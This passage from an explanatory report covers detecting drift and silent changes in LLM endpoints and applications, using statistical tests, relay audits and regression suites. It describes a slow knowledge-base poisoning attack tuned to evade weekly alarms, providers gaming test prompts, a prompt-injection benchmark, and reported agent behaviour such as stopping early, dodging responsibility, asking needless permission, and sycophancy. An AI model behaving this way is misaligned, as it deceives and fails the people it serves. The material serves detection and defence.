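| 26 March to 10 April | Deletion of old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour | Faster, cheaper resumption | A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, which caused forgetfulness and odd tool choices |
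| 16 to 20 April | A system prompt limit of 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in final replies | Shorter output | One evaluation fell by 3% |

Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Anthropic's tests detected a slight loss of quality at medium effort, but the company accepted it in exchange for much shorter waits. This was a poor decision, but a better test might not have prevented it because the company already knew about the loss of quality.

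The memory bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce, and one of them suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers needed more than a week to find the cause.

Anthropic tested the word limit for several weeks and saw no decline on the evaluations it ran. It found the 3% drop only during the later investigation, when engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. Removing lines this way, called ablation, is especially useful when several changes overlap. In this case, each change affected different users on a different schedule, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline.

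Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, reports that Anthropic at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Anthropic published the full explanation on 23 April, seven weeks after the first change. A person might notice a worse reply and correct it, but one user quoted by InfoQ pointed out that in an automated process the mistake can go unnoticed until several tasks later.

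### What users' logs showed

Some users had better evidence than a general impression. Stella Laurenzo, who directs an AI group at the chipmaker AMD, published an analysis of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. According to LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026), she concluded that Claude Code had shifted from reading files and gathering context first to editing first.

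Claw Times, citing The Register, gives some of Laurenzo's figures. The average number of times Claude Code read code before an edit fell from 6.6 to 2. Her team also ran a script to detect when the agent stopped too early, avoided responsibility for a problem or asked for unnecessary permission. The script detected no cases before 8 March, then an average of ten a day until the end of the month.

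These counts are useful because they describe what the agent did, whether or not anyone liked the result. They are weaker evidence about the cause. Laurenzo also reported that the agent was reasoning less, but in the Hacker News thread *Issue*, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied that a February update had hidden the reasoning text from users. The logs could therefore have contained less reasoning even if the model did just as much. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* notes that Claude had generated the report, which is another reason to check its interpretation.

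InfoQ says the symptoms closely match Anthropic's three causes, but the dates only partly fit. People were already discussing Laurenzo's report on 6 April, so it can't reflect the word limit introduced on 16 April. The memory bug appeared on 26 March, too late to explain the problems that began on 8 March. The lower default effort started at about the right time, but Laurenzo wrote on Hacker News that the problem persisted at maximum effort. She had also turned off adaptive thinking, a February change that lets the model decide how long to reason, so that doesn't explain her results either. Some other change may have contributed, or her team's work may have changed, but the logs alone aren't enough to tell.

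Other outside measurements gave mixed results. Nolan reports that the security company TrustedSec measured a 47% drop in Claude's code quality, based on defects, security issues and completed tasks. But Veracode, another security company, found that Claude Opus 4.7 introduced vulnerabilities in 52% of tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1. Veracode compared two models, so its result is only weak evidence about a change in the product around them.

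### New requests to an unchanged assistant

As in the earlier example of extra broken kettles in December, a shop's overall results can shift without any drift. Let q(x) be the share of requests of type x, and p(x) the probability that the assistant pays such a request. The overall share of requests that it pays is

R = Σ q(x) p(x).

Suppose the assistant pays 95% of claims for broken items that come with a photograph and 5% of those that don't. In March, 80% of customers attach one, so

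R = 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 77%.

If only 60% attach one in June, the same calculation gives 59%, although p(x) is the same for both types of claim. A developer who saw only the fall from 77% to 59% might blame the model and edit a system prompt that was working well.

New kinds of request can also expose existing weaknesses. If a kettle shop starts selling knives, its application will get questions about injuries, which none of its tests covered. Similarly, by 2025 many more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year before, and OpenAI's safety work hadn't focused on this use. A tendency to agree with the user is much more harmful when the user asks about their marriage than when they ask about a spreadsheet.

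### Long conversations and stored notes

An application can also change its own inputs as it runs. An agent adds each tool result to the text that the model receives on the next step. SyFI TraceLab, which displays recordings of programming agents, shows this text growing towards the model's limit until the application compacts it and the session continues with a much smaller context. If the shop's assistant did this, the summary might keep "customer reported a broken kettle" but drop "still waiting for a photograph", and the assistant could issue the refund too early.

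Long conversations also give users more opportunities to change the model's answers. Bot Mutiny's *Chatbots can change correct climate answers when challenged* (2026) describes an experiment by UNESCO and University College London with fifteen models that had first answered factual questions correctly. After repeated challenges, every model accepted some of the user's incorrect views. These changes happened within single conversations, so they aren't behavioural drift in themselves, but they can last if an application saves a mistaken conclusion as a note and reads it in later conversations. OpenAI found that stored memories made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad increase.

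*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) makes much stronger claims about groups of agents that work together for a long time. It reports that the success rate fell from 87.3% for stable systems to 50.6% for drifted ones, and that noticeable drift appeared after a median of 73 interactions. These figures are projections from 847 simulated workflows, not measurements of agents in use. Rath modelled the agents on the characteristics of GPT-4 and two Claude models, and set the correct outcomes through the simulation's parameters, so the results depend on how realistic those assumptions are. The paper's small p-values show only that the simulated groups differ from each other.

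The measure of drift is also partly circular. Rath's "Agent Stability Index" combines twelve quantities, including how often a person has to intervene. Rath then reports that systems with a low index need about three times as many interventions, but some of that difference follows from the definition. The individual quantities, especially the order of tool calls and the length of replies, could still be useful to a company with real logs.

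Evaluators can test directly whether a long-running agent's stored notes and conversation history have changed its behaviour. They give the same new request many times to a copy of the agent that has this text and to a fresh agent that doesn't, using the same model, prompt and documents for both. If the copy shows the changed behaviour more often, the accumulated text is probably the cause.

### Attacks that resemble drift

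An attacker could exploit the same process by gradually changing what an application reads. Suppose the shop's assistant consults a collection of resolved cases, to which the shop automatically adds customers' own accounts of how their complaints ended. Over several weeks, an attacker submits dozens of accounts in which the shop waived the photograph. None contains an instruction, and any one could be true. As they accumulate, the assistant finds more precedents for paying without evidence. The loan fraud that Libicki imagined in 1994 worked similarly, with many small false signals that led software to trust the wrong bank.

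Such an attack could escape an alarm that detects only sudden changes. Suppose the assistant initially pays 5% of claims without a photograph, and the attacker raises this by two percentage points a week. After twelve weeks, it pays 29%. An alarm that sounds when the rate is more than five points above the previous week's would never sound. If it compared each week's rate with the original 5% instead, it would sound in the third week, when the rate reached 11%.

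The rate alone can't show whether someone intended the change. Careless staff or honest customers who happened to get exceptions could add the same misleading cases. The developers could restore the collection as it was in March and replay the same requests. If the assistant goes back to asking for photographs, they know the new entries caused the change, but they still have to find out who wrote them. Forty entries from three recently created accounts would suggest an attack. If the shop's own staff wrote them, a misunderstanding about the policy would be a more likely explanation.

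This is only possible if the shop keeps old versions of its documents and stored notes, with the author and date of each change. The shop could also require staff to approve new cases before the assistant uses them as precedents. Approval takes time, and a patient attacker might still get a few plausible entries through, but could no longer change the assistant's behaviour just by submitting more.

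## How can a change in behaviour be detected from outside?

A company that uses a provider's model through an API can check for changes in behaviour by sending the model the same text at different times, such as in March and in June, and comparing the replies. It can't inspect the weights or the servers, and the provider may not announce a change.

A developer could detect a change more simply if the provider supplied an identifier. OpenAI's older interface returns a field called system_fingerprint with each reply, which is supposed to identify the configuration that produced it. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) collected 69,600 of these values from six model names over two months, using the same prompt, settings and account throughout. The most stable name, a dated version of GPT-4o, returned 37 different values, and the most common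 appeared in only 18.8% of replies. Another name returned 223. A developer who treated every new value as a change would get alarms almost constantly, and the values don't show whether the answers changed. OpenAI has since marked the field as deprecated.

### Why two different answers prove nothing

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose the assistant begins its reply to a certain request with "Yes" half the time and "No" half the time. Two identical requests a minute apart will get different first words 50% of the time, even though the assistant's behaviour hasn't changed. A match doesn't show that behaviour has stayed the same, either. If the share of "Yes" rose from 50% in March to 90% in June, the first words of one reply from each month would still match half the time.

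Even with random sampling turned off, the same prompt can produce different outputs. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) explains that a server processes several customers' requests together, and the other requests in the batch slightly affect the arithmetic. Successive requests may also go to different machines.

The tester therefore has to compare distributions of answers. Let P(y | x) be the probability that the endpoint gave answer y to prompt x in the reference period, and Q(y | x) the probability that it does so today. The null hypothesis is that nothing has changed:

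H₀: P(y | x) = Q(y | x) for every tested prompt x and every answer y.

The tester chooses a statistic that measures how far apart the two sets of samples are. The p-value is the probability, if H₀ is true, of a distance at least as large as the one observed. If the p-value falls below a significance level chosen in advance, often 5%, the tester rejects H₀. The test's power is the probability of rejecting H₀ when a change of a given size has happened.

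A permutation test gives a p-value with few assumptions. The tester pools the March and June samples, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and measures the distance between the groups. After thousands of random splits, the p-value is the share of splits with a distance at least as large as the one between the actual March and June samples. If nothing changed, the labels "March" and "June" are arbitrary, so the actual distance should be similar to those from random splits.

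### Tracking log probabilities

One sampled token reveals little about the probabilities it was drawn from, but some endpoints also return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. Chauvin and colleagues use these in log probability tracking, which sends the single letter "x" and requests one token of output with the log probabilities of the top 5 to 20 candidates.

These numbers fluctuate from request to request, so the method averages them. Let ā₁(i) be the average log probability of token i in the first period, ā₂(i) its average in the second, and n the number of different tokens that appeared in either period. The statistic is

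S = (1/n) Σ |ā₁(i) − ā₂(i)|.

For example, if three tokens' averages moved by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, S would be 0.2. When a token is missing from a reply's list, the method gives it the lowest value on that list, because its true value can't be higher. A permutation test then turns S into a p-value.

The letter "x" could reveal a change in a model that handles refunds, because further training or compression usually alters weights throughout a model and so tends to affect its output on unrelated prompts too. To test this, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five open models by training them further, deleting weights or adding noise. The method distinguished altered models from unaltered ones with an AUROC of 0.915, and could detect a single further training step on one conversation. However, the largest of these models had only eight billion parameters, so the result may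 not carry over exactly to the much larger models that companies rent.

The researchers also tracked 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers for over four months in 2025, sending one request an hour to each. Each hour, they compared the latest 24 samples with the 24 before them. They reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This rule flagged 37 suspected changes across 29 endpoints and seven providers, or about 0.86 changes per endpoint per year.

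Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. This is partly because most of the endpoints served such models. But OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure, which mainly serve closed models, accounted for about a quarter of the monitoring time and only three of the changes, when equal rates would have given them about ten. The company that hosts an open-weight model can compress it, change the software that runs it or switch to another version, even though the published weights stay the same.

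The changes are "suspected" because nobody confirmed them. Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about some of the earlier cases. Two didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius wouldn't give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. In one of the 37 cases, the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens changed. This was probably a superficial change to the tokenizer, the software that converts between text and tokens.

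The strict alarm rule probably missed many smaller changes. It compares each day only with the day before, so it could also miss slow changes, as could the week-by-week alarm in the earlier example of planted refund cases.

The main obstacle is limited access to log probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models, returned them.

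### Prompts on which two tokens are nearly tied

Without log probabilities, the tester has to estimate probabilities by counting sampled tokens. The number of samples this takes depends heavily on the prompt.

Before a model produces probabilities, it computes a raw score for each token, called a logit. Suppose only two tokens, A and B, have a realistic chance, and A's logit is higher than B's by g. The probability of A is

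P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T)),

where T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. At a high temperature, the choice approaches a coin toss. As the temperature approaches zero, the token with the higher logit almost always wins.

Now suppose the provider updates the model, and the update raises g by 0.4 on two different prompts. On one, A and B were tied, so g was 0 and A had a probability of 50%. On the other, A was a clear favourite at 99%, which means g was ln 99, or about 4.6. At temperature 1, the new probabilities are

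1 / (1 + e^(−0.4)) ≈ 59.9% for the tied prompt, and

1 / (1 + e^(−5.0)) ≈ 99.3% for the clear favourite.

The same shift in the logits moves one probability by ten percentage points and the other by a third of a point. To detect a move from p₁ to p₂ with 80% power at 5% significance, the tester needs about

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

samples in each period. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. This gives roughly 400 samples per period for the tied prompt and 12,000 for the other.

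A low temperature makes the contrast far greater. At T = 0.1, the formula divides the gap by 0.1, so a shift of 0.4 has the effect of a shift of 4.

| Prompt | Temperature | P(A) before | P(A) after | Samples per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tied | 1 | 50% | 59.9% | about 400 |
| Clear favourite | 1 | 99% | 99.3% | about 12,000 |
| Tied | 0.1 | 50% | 98.2% | about 10 |
| Clear favourite | 0.1 | almost exactly 100% | almost exactly 100% | impossibly many |

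In the last row, B would appear less than once in 10¹⁹ samples both before and after the update, so the tester would never see a difference.

For a small shift δ, the strength of the signal in each sample is roughly

p(1 − p) × (δ/T)².

Lowering the temperature increases the second factor, but unless the tokens are nearly tied, it also pushes p towards 0 or 1, which shrinks the first factor towards zero. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) proved a general version of this in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. As the temperature approaches zero, the signal disappears if a single token is most likely, but grows without limit for almost any small change to the model if two or more tokens are tied for most likely.

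Two nearly tied tokens can swap places between identical requests, even at temperature zero, because computers round the logits and batching makes them fluctuate slightly. Chauvin and colleagues use this effect in a method called B3IT. It sends many very short prompts, three times each, at the lowest temperature. It keeps the prompts that produce more than one answer, called border inputs, and samples each one 50 times as a reference. Each later check sends five border inputs three times each, or 15 requests.

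The simplest alarm would go off whenever a token appears in one set of samples but not in the other, but with so few samples this would be far too sensitive. If an unchanged prompt is split evenly between two tokens, three samples all give the same token with probability 2 × 0.5³, or 25%. The chance that this happens on at least one of five prompts is 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 76%. In their experiments, the researchers instead measured how much the token frequencies differed and averaged this over the prompts. In live monitoring, they also required the average to stay low for at least four days and then high for at least as long.

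B3IT reached an AUROC of 0.9 on altered versions of nine small open models, and 0.87 when the alteration was a single training step. The researchers found at least one border input on 102 of 131 commercial endpoints. In an earlier run, they checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them, in which the provider redirected requests for one Mistral model to a newer model with twice as many parameters.

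Border inputs are specific to a model, so the tester may have to search for new ones after a change. In the live study, this search cost about half a cent per endpoint.

The same arithmetic should apply to whole refund decisions. A request that the assistant approves about half the time, perhaps because the photograph is blurry, is a much more sensitive test for drift than one it approves 99% of the time. A shop that puts only clear cases in its regression suite may therefore be slow to notice a small change.

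### False alarms from testing every hour

A test at 5% significance raises a false alarm in one of every twenty comparisons where nothing has changed. Independent hourly tests would raise an average of 1.2 false alarms a day, with about a 71% chance of at least one. Tests that share most of their data give similar results, so their false alarms come in clusters, but a tester who keeps testing will eventually get a false alarm.

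*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) measured false alarms from a common monitoring rule, which tests the most recent observations at 5% significance and repeats the test after every new observation. On data streams in which nothing changed, the rule raised a false alarm 75% of the time. When Li introduced a real change partway through, 16 of the rule's 60 alarms came before the change.

The tester could use a stricter threshold to reduce false alarms. A month of hourly checks is 720 tests, so each test could use a significance level of 0.05/720, or about 0.00007, to keep the chance of any false alarm that month below 5%. But a permutation test needs at least 14,400 random splits to produce a p-value that small, and the stricter threshold would miss more real changes. The tester also has to fix the number of tests in advance. Log probability tracking uses a cruder version of this approach, a threshold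 of 12 standard deviations with no stated false alarm probability.

Another solution is to accumulate evidence in a form that the tester may inspect at any time. As *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) explains, an e-value is a number, never negative, whose expected value is at most 1 if H₀ is true, whatever has happened so far. The tester computes one from each new batch of data and multiplies them together:

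M = e₁ × e₂ × … × eₜ.

By Ville's inequality, if H₀ is true, the probability that M ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however long the monitoring lasts. To keep the probability of a false alarm to at most 5%, the tester raises an alarm when M reaches 20.

The method works like a series of bets against H₀. Suppose token A appeared 50% of the time in the reference period. The tester starts with $1 and, after each new sample, multiplies it by 1.2 if the token is A and by 0.8 if it isn't. If the probability is still 50%, the expected multiplier is

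0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1,

so the tester can't expect to make money. If the probability has risen to 60%, the sum typically grows by about 2% per sample and reaches $20 after roughly 150 samples. That is fewer than the 400 per period in the near-tie example, but the comparison flatters the bet, which assumes that the tester knows the old probability exactly and has guessed the direction of the change.

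*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to endpoints. Its system, Stability Monitor, sends an endpoint 800 short requests based on a fixed set of prompts. It converts each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together. The 800 embeddings form a fingerprint of the endpoint at that time.

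For each prompt, the system then computes the energy distance between the old replies X and the new replies Y:

2E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|.

Here X′ and Y′ are further replies from the same periods as X and Y, and E means the average. The formula compares the average distance between periods with that within each period, and it equals zero if the distributions are identical. The system adds up the distances for all the prompts and uses a permutation test to get a p-value. It then combines the p-values from successive fingerprints using e-value methods. When the total evidence passes a threshold, the system reports a change and starts again from a new baseline.

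The baseline stays the same until there is an alarm, so many small changes in the same direction can add up to a detectable one. But if the baseline fingerprint happened to be unusual, it would bias every later comparison in the same way, and the simple guarantee for e-values may not cover this.

In controlled tests, Leshin and colleagues changed the model's family, its version, the software that ran it and the precision of its weights. The monitor detected each change on the next fingerprint. It needed 18 fingerprints to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, presumably because no single comparison gave strong enough evidence.

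They also monitored companies that host Kimi K2, an open-weight model. In November 2025, almost every fingerprint from DeepInfra's endpoint triggered an alarm, while the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, stayed stable. An endpoint that sends requests to several kinds of machine might behave like DeepInfra's all the time, without changing at any particular moment. In December, the monitor flagged a change at Parasail, another host, which confirmed that it had switched hardware providers because a machine had failed.

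When a company scores its assistant's replies with a model judge, the judge can change too, so a fall in scores may mean that the assistant has become worse or that the judge has become stricter. Li suggests keeping a fixed set of old replies that people have graded and having the judge score them regularly. Because these replies never change, any shift in their scores must come from a change in the judge. Li tested this by replacing the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash partway through, and the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs.

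### Is the promised model behind the endpoint?

Some companies buy access to models through a relay, a reseller that forwards requests to many providers. A dishonest relay could send the requests to a cheaper model and charge for the expensive one. To check for this, the tester compares two endpoints on the same day instead of one endpoint on two dates. The null hypothesis is still that both sets of answers come from the same distribution.

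When asked to choose at random, models strongly favour some answers over others. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked 165 models trivial questions of this kind, such as to pick a random number between 1 and 100. The patterns differed enough between models that about a hundred one-token answers could verify a model's identity with an error rate below 11%.

In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) use such preferences to audit a relay. They ask it five questions, 50 times each, and each question has a short list of options such as letters, numbers or colours. They compare the answers with 1,000 stored answers per question from a trusted endpoint, usually the model developer's own. A chi-squared test, a standard test for differences in counts, gives a p-value for each question.

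Two models may agree on four questions and differ sharply on the fifth, so a plain average could hide the difference. The researchers instead combine the five p-values with

C = (1/5) Σ tan[π(½ − pⱼ)],

which gives very small p-values enormous weight. If one p-value is 0.001 and the other four are 0.5, the terms are about 318 and four zeros, so C is about 64. This converts back to a combined p-value of 0.005, which is strong evidence even though four of the five questions showed nothing.

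Miao and colleagues tested 16 models, substituting each one for every other. For the four promised models they examined in most detail, the audit was correct more than 99.5% of the time. It could usually distinguish models from the same family.

A relay can also fail the audit while serving the right model. DeepSeek Flash passed at most 1% of audits when the researchers added an instruction such as to answer directly or in lowercase. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was less sensitive and passed at least 69% of audits after minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt. Relays and hosts often add their own instructions or change the default settings, so a failed audit isn't proof of fraud.

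*API-TAIL* (2026) widens the null hypothesis to cover a range of honest settings. It suits open-weight models because the tester has to run the promised model on their own machine and measure how improbable each reply is under that model. An unusual temperature or an added instruction tends to make all the replies slightly more or less probable, while a relay that secretly uses another model for some requests produces a few extremely improbable replies. The method therefore adjusts for the overall shift and then counts the extreme cases.

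API-TAIL had a false alarm rate of at most 6.9% on 26 endpoints that appeared to be honest. When a relay used a substitute model for 10% of requests and the tester sent 200 requests, API-TAIL detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute model and settings. In one of the other three, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, it never detected the substitution. Two older tests had no power to detect the main substitutes once they had to tolerate the same range of honest settings.

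For an agent, comparing the model's actions may be more useful than comparing its text. *AgentProv* (2026) offers the model several tools that do the same job and tests whether the suspect endpoint picks each tool as often as the trusted one does. An added system prompt changes the wording of replies but doesn't necessarily change the choice of tool, so comparing tool choices should cause fewer false alarms than comparing text.

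### Cost, access and sensitivity

| Method | Access needed | Cost | Smallest change caught in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | Log probabilities | $0.14 a year for hourly checks | One training step |
| B3IT | Text, from an endpoint with border inputs | $2.20 a year for hourly checks | One training step, less reliably |
| Behavioural fingerprints | Text | 800 short requests per fingerprint | Temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, after 18 fingerprints |
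| Relay audit by Miao and colleagues | Text, and a trusted endpoint to compare with | $0.003 to $0.048 per audit | A different model from the same family, or a small change in settings |
| API-TAIL | Text, and the promised model's weights | Under $0.16 per audit, plus a few minutes on a graphics processor | A substitute for 10% of requests, in most cases |

The yearly costs are based on GPT-4.1 prices. B3IT costs about 15 times as much as log probability tracking because it sends 15 requests per check instead of one. Any shop could afford either method. Asking a model 100 algebra questions every hour would cost more, at $332 a year, and detect small changes less well. Fingerprinting a model every hour would take about seven million requests a year, so Stability Monitor usually runs every few hours.

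The researchers tested different changes on different models, so the last column doesn't rank the methods. A company that buys access to a closed model directly from its developer would probably start with log probability tracking if the endpoint supports it, and with B3IT otherwise. The relay audits are relevant only if the company buys access through someone else.

### A changed endpoint and an unchanged shop

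An alarm from any of these tests shows that the endpoint's outputs have changed, but not whether a new model or a new graphics card caused the change, or whether the assistant now makes worse decisions. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) compared DeepSeek's own endpoint with six other companies' endpoints for the same model. All six differed from DeepSeek's by a clear statistical margin, yet the size of the difference had little detectable relationship with accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a difficult science exam.

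Seven endpoints are too few to rule out such a relationship, and an exam with short questions may not reveal every problem. Wu and colleagues also measured occasional extreme deviations, which were largest at DigitalOcean. On Terminal-Bench, a set of programming tasks, that endpoint passed 82.6% of the tasks that needed the least output but only 13.6% of those that needed the most. The deviations may not have caused the drop, because longer tasks are often harder and the gap between DigitalOcean and the other endpoints didn't grow steadily with task length. A very sensitive test will flag many harmless changes, so the shop needs other evidence to decide which changes matter.

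A fault that affects few requests can also go unnoticed. If 0.8% of requests go to a misconfigured server, as initially happened with one of Anthropic's faults in 2025, then 24 hourly requests have only about an 18% chance of reaching that server. A dishonest provider could hide a change even more effectively by recognising the test prompts and sending only those to the right model. This would not be hard when the test prompt is the letter "x", sent every hour on the hour.

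The most important limitation for the shop is that these tests cover only the model endpoint. They send the letter "x" to the model without the shop's system prompt, refund policy or tools. If a note on the policy page leads the assistant to waive the requirement for photographs, as in the earlier example, every test of the endpoint will still pass. Tests of Anthropic's API would also have missed the three product changes that made Claude Code worse.

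The shop can catch such changes by applying the same statistics to the whole application. It would repeatedly run its regression suite on a test copy of the assistant, with the current policy page and tools but no real money, and record whether each run ends in a refund. The null hypothesis is that the assistant grants each refund request as often as it did in March. Each run costs far more than a single token, so the shop can't afford thousands of them an hour, and it makes sense to include borderline requests, for which a few hundred runs are enough to detect a change.

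## How do you tell whether a change has done harm?

Suppose the kettle shop's model provider releases a new version, and the assistant now decides some borderline refund requests differently. The new decisions may be better, so to tell whether the change has done harm, the shop needs to know whether the assistant breaks the refund policy or refuses honest customers more often, and whether attackers can manipulate it more easily.

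*RADE* (2026) suggests starting with the share of requests whose outcome changes between two versions:

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)],

where g(x) is the outcome for request x, such as paying, refusing or passing the case to staff. A high D isn't a failure in itself, but it tells the shop which requests to inspect. It misses changes within an outcome, such as a refusal that now gives the wrong reason.

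### Tests written from the refund policy

In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose that a company write down what its application must do, set a measurable threshold for each type of risk, and hold back any update that misses a threshold. The shop might require the application to give no refunds for missing parcels when the courier has proof of delivery, and to pay at least 98% of valid claims. Separate thresholds prevent an improvement in one area from hiding a failure in another. Each rule should have test cases on both sides of its limit, such as parcels dispatched 13 and 14 days ago.

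Chishti and colleagues ran 25 programming prompts on seven Claude models. Database and login functions stayed stable, but tasks that required a strict output format changed a lot. One database function written by Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. They suspected a silent change by the provider, but they ran each prompt only three to five times, so ordinary randomness could also explain it. They set their thresholds by intuition and could not measure how much of the relevant behaviour their prompts covered.

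*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning a fixed suite after any change to the model, the prompts or how the application ranks documents, and after major document updates. The shop should probably include minor updates too, since a single note on the policy page made the assistant waive photographs. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* adds that the test copy should have the same model version, prompts, tools and permissions as the live product.

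### Replaying recorded requests

A test suite covers only situations that someone thought of. The shop can also take a thousand real requests from May, restore the order records as they were then, and run both versions on those requests with payments switched off. Staff then review the cases where the outcomes differ.

Comparing the old and new versions case by case can reveal damage that an average hides. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) studies "negative flips", which are cases that the old version gets right and the new one gets wrong. Asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 correctly chose the blue whale, but its successor chose the howler monkey. On one set of programming tasks, each older model solved between 121 and 296, and its successor failed 17 to 40 of those. The models were small, with seven to nine billion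 parameters.

Sheng and Lu also tried to predict the flips from signals such as the new model's confidence, so that an application could send risky cases back to the old version. No signal worked best for every task and update, and the approach works only while the old version is still available.

Replay works less well for long conversations. If the new version asks for a photograph where the old one asked for an order number, the customer's recorded reply no longer fits. The tester can stop the replay at that point or let a simulated customer continue, but a simulated customer may not behave like a real one.

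### Gradual release and live samples

In a gradual release, the shop gives the new version to a random 5% of customers and compares their results with everyone else's. This shows how real customers react, which a replay can't. But any harm affects those customers, and the shop has to choose measures that would reveal it. OpenAI's trial of its sycophantic GPT-4o update looked good because the company measured what users liked.

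Staff should also read a random sample of live conversations after the release. The sample has to include conversations that ended without a refund, or staff will miss honest customers who gave up after a wrongful refusal. They can add more conversations from risky groups, but should reweight these before including them in the overall rate.

| Method | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
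| Regression suite | Breaches of rules with agreed outcomes | Situations that nobody wrote a test for |
| Replay | Changed decisions on real requests | New kinds of request and later turns of a conversation |
| Gradual release | Effects on real customers, including their reactions | Rare harms, and harms that the chosen measure doesn't record |
| Random live sample | Unexpected problems, including wrongful refusals | Rare harms, and lies that reviewers can't check |

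### How many cases does a comparison need?

Suppose the old version breaks the policy in 2% of cases, and the shop wants to detect a rise to 4%. With 80% power at the 5% significance level, the formula used earlier for nearly tied tokens gives

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96] / (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,140

cases per version. A suite of 200 requests would produce about four violations before the update and eight after it, and would detect the doubling only about a fifth of the time.

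The 1,140 cases must be independent. Running 228 requests five times each also gives 1,140 results, but repeated runs of the same request tend to give similar results. If the correlation between results for the same request is 0.5, the 1,140 results provide only as much information as 1,140 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 380 independent cases.

The calculation assumes that each version gets different cases. If both versions get the same ones, the shop can use McNemar's test, which looks only at cases where exactly one version breaks the policy. If the versions are equally good, each such case is as likely to go against the old version as the new one, like a coin toss. Let b be the share of cases where only the new version breaks the policy, and c the share where only the old one does. The shop then needs about

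n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (b + c) / (b − c)²

cases. A rise from 2% to 4% means that b − c is two percentage points, but b + c depends on how far the two versions fail on the same cases.

| Only the new version fails | Only the old version fails | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 0.0% | about 390 |
| 2.5% | 0.5% | about 590 |
| 3.9% | 1.9% | about 1,140 |

In the last row, the versions fail independently, so pairing doesn't reduce the number of runs, although the shop still needs only one set of cases instead of two. Random variation between runs brings the results closer to this row.

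*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of prompt injection against agents that use the command line, used this test to compare two agent programs running the same model. Of the same 90 attacks, 20 succeeded against one program and 16 against the other. The p-value was 0.52, so the difference could easily be chance.

Pairing isn't possible in a gradual release because each conversation goes to only one version. If a large shop's assistant proposes 2,000 refunds a day and 5% of them come from the new version, it takes more than eleven days to collect 1,140 proposed refunds from that version.

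### Harms too rare to count

Suppose the assistant reveals another customer's address in one conversation in 10,000, and an update doubles this rate. The same formula gives a sample size of about 235,000 conversations per version, so thousands of customers might talk to the updated version before anyone could be sure it was worse.

The shop can instead write test cases only for the situation in which the harm occurs. Suppose one conversation in 500 involves a question about someone else's order, and the assistant reveals the address in 5% of those. The overall rate is then one in 10,000. If the update raises the rate in that situation from 5% to 10%, about 430 test cases per version are enough to detect the increase.

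Detecting harm from a change depends on knowing where to look. For severe harms that nobody anticipated, ordinary code can check every live transaction instead of a sample, and fixed limits can cap the loss. A single confirmed leak should be enough reason to pause a release. The OWASP AI Exchange warns against dismissing rare but high-impact outcomes just because testers seldom saw them.

### Did the money move?

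Each test also needs a way to decide whether the assistant passed. Where possible, a program should compare the final state of the system with the correct one, as τ-bench does. For the shop, the program would check whether a refund was paid, how much it was and which card it went to. For valid claims, the correct state has to include a refund, or an assistant that refuses everyone will pass.

Nguyen and colleagues graded their attacks in two ways. A model judge read the record of each run, and programs checked for concrete evidence such as stolen files or changed passwords. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, the attack success rate fell from 26.3% to 12.6% according to the judge, but only from 25.8% to 19.6% according to the programs, so the improvement was more than twice as large by the judge's grades. The programs can make mistakes too, but the judge agreed only moderately with people who graded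 a sample of the runs (Cohen's kappa of 0.53), and it tended to miss successful attacks.

A final-state check can't show whether the assistant invented a rule about original packaging or was rude to a customer. The shop needs people or a model judge to assess that.

### Calibrating a model judge

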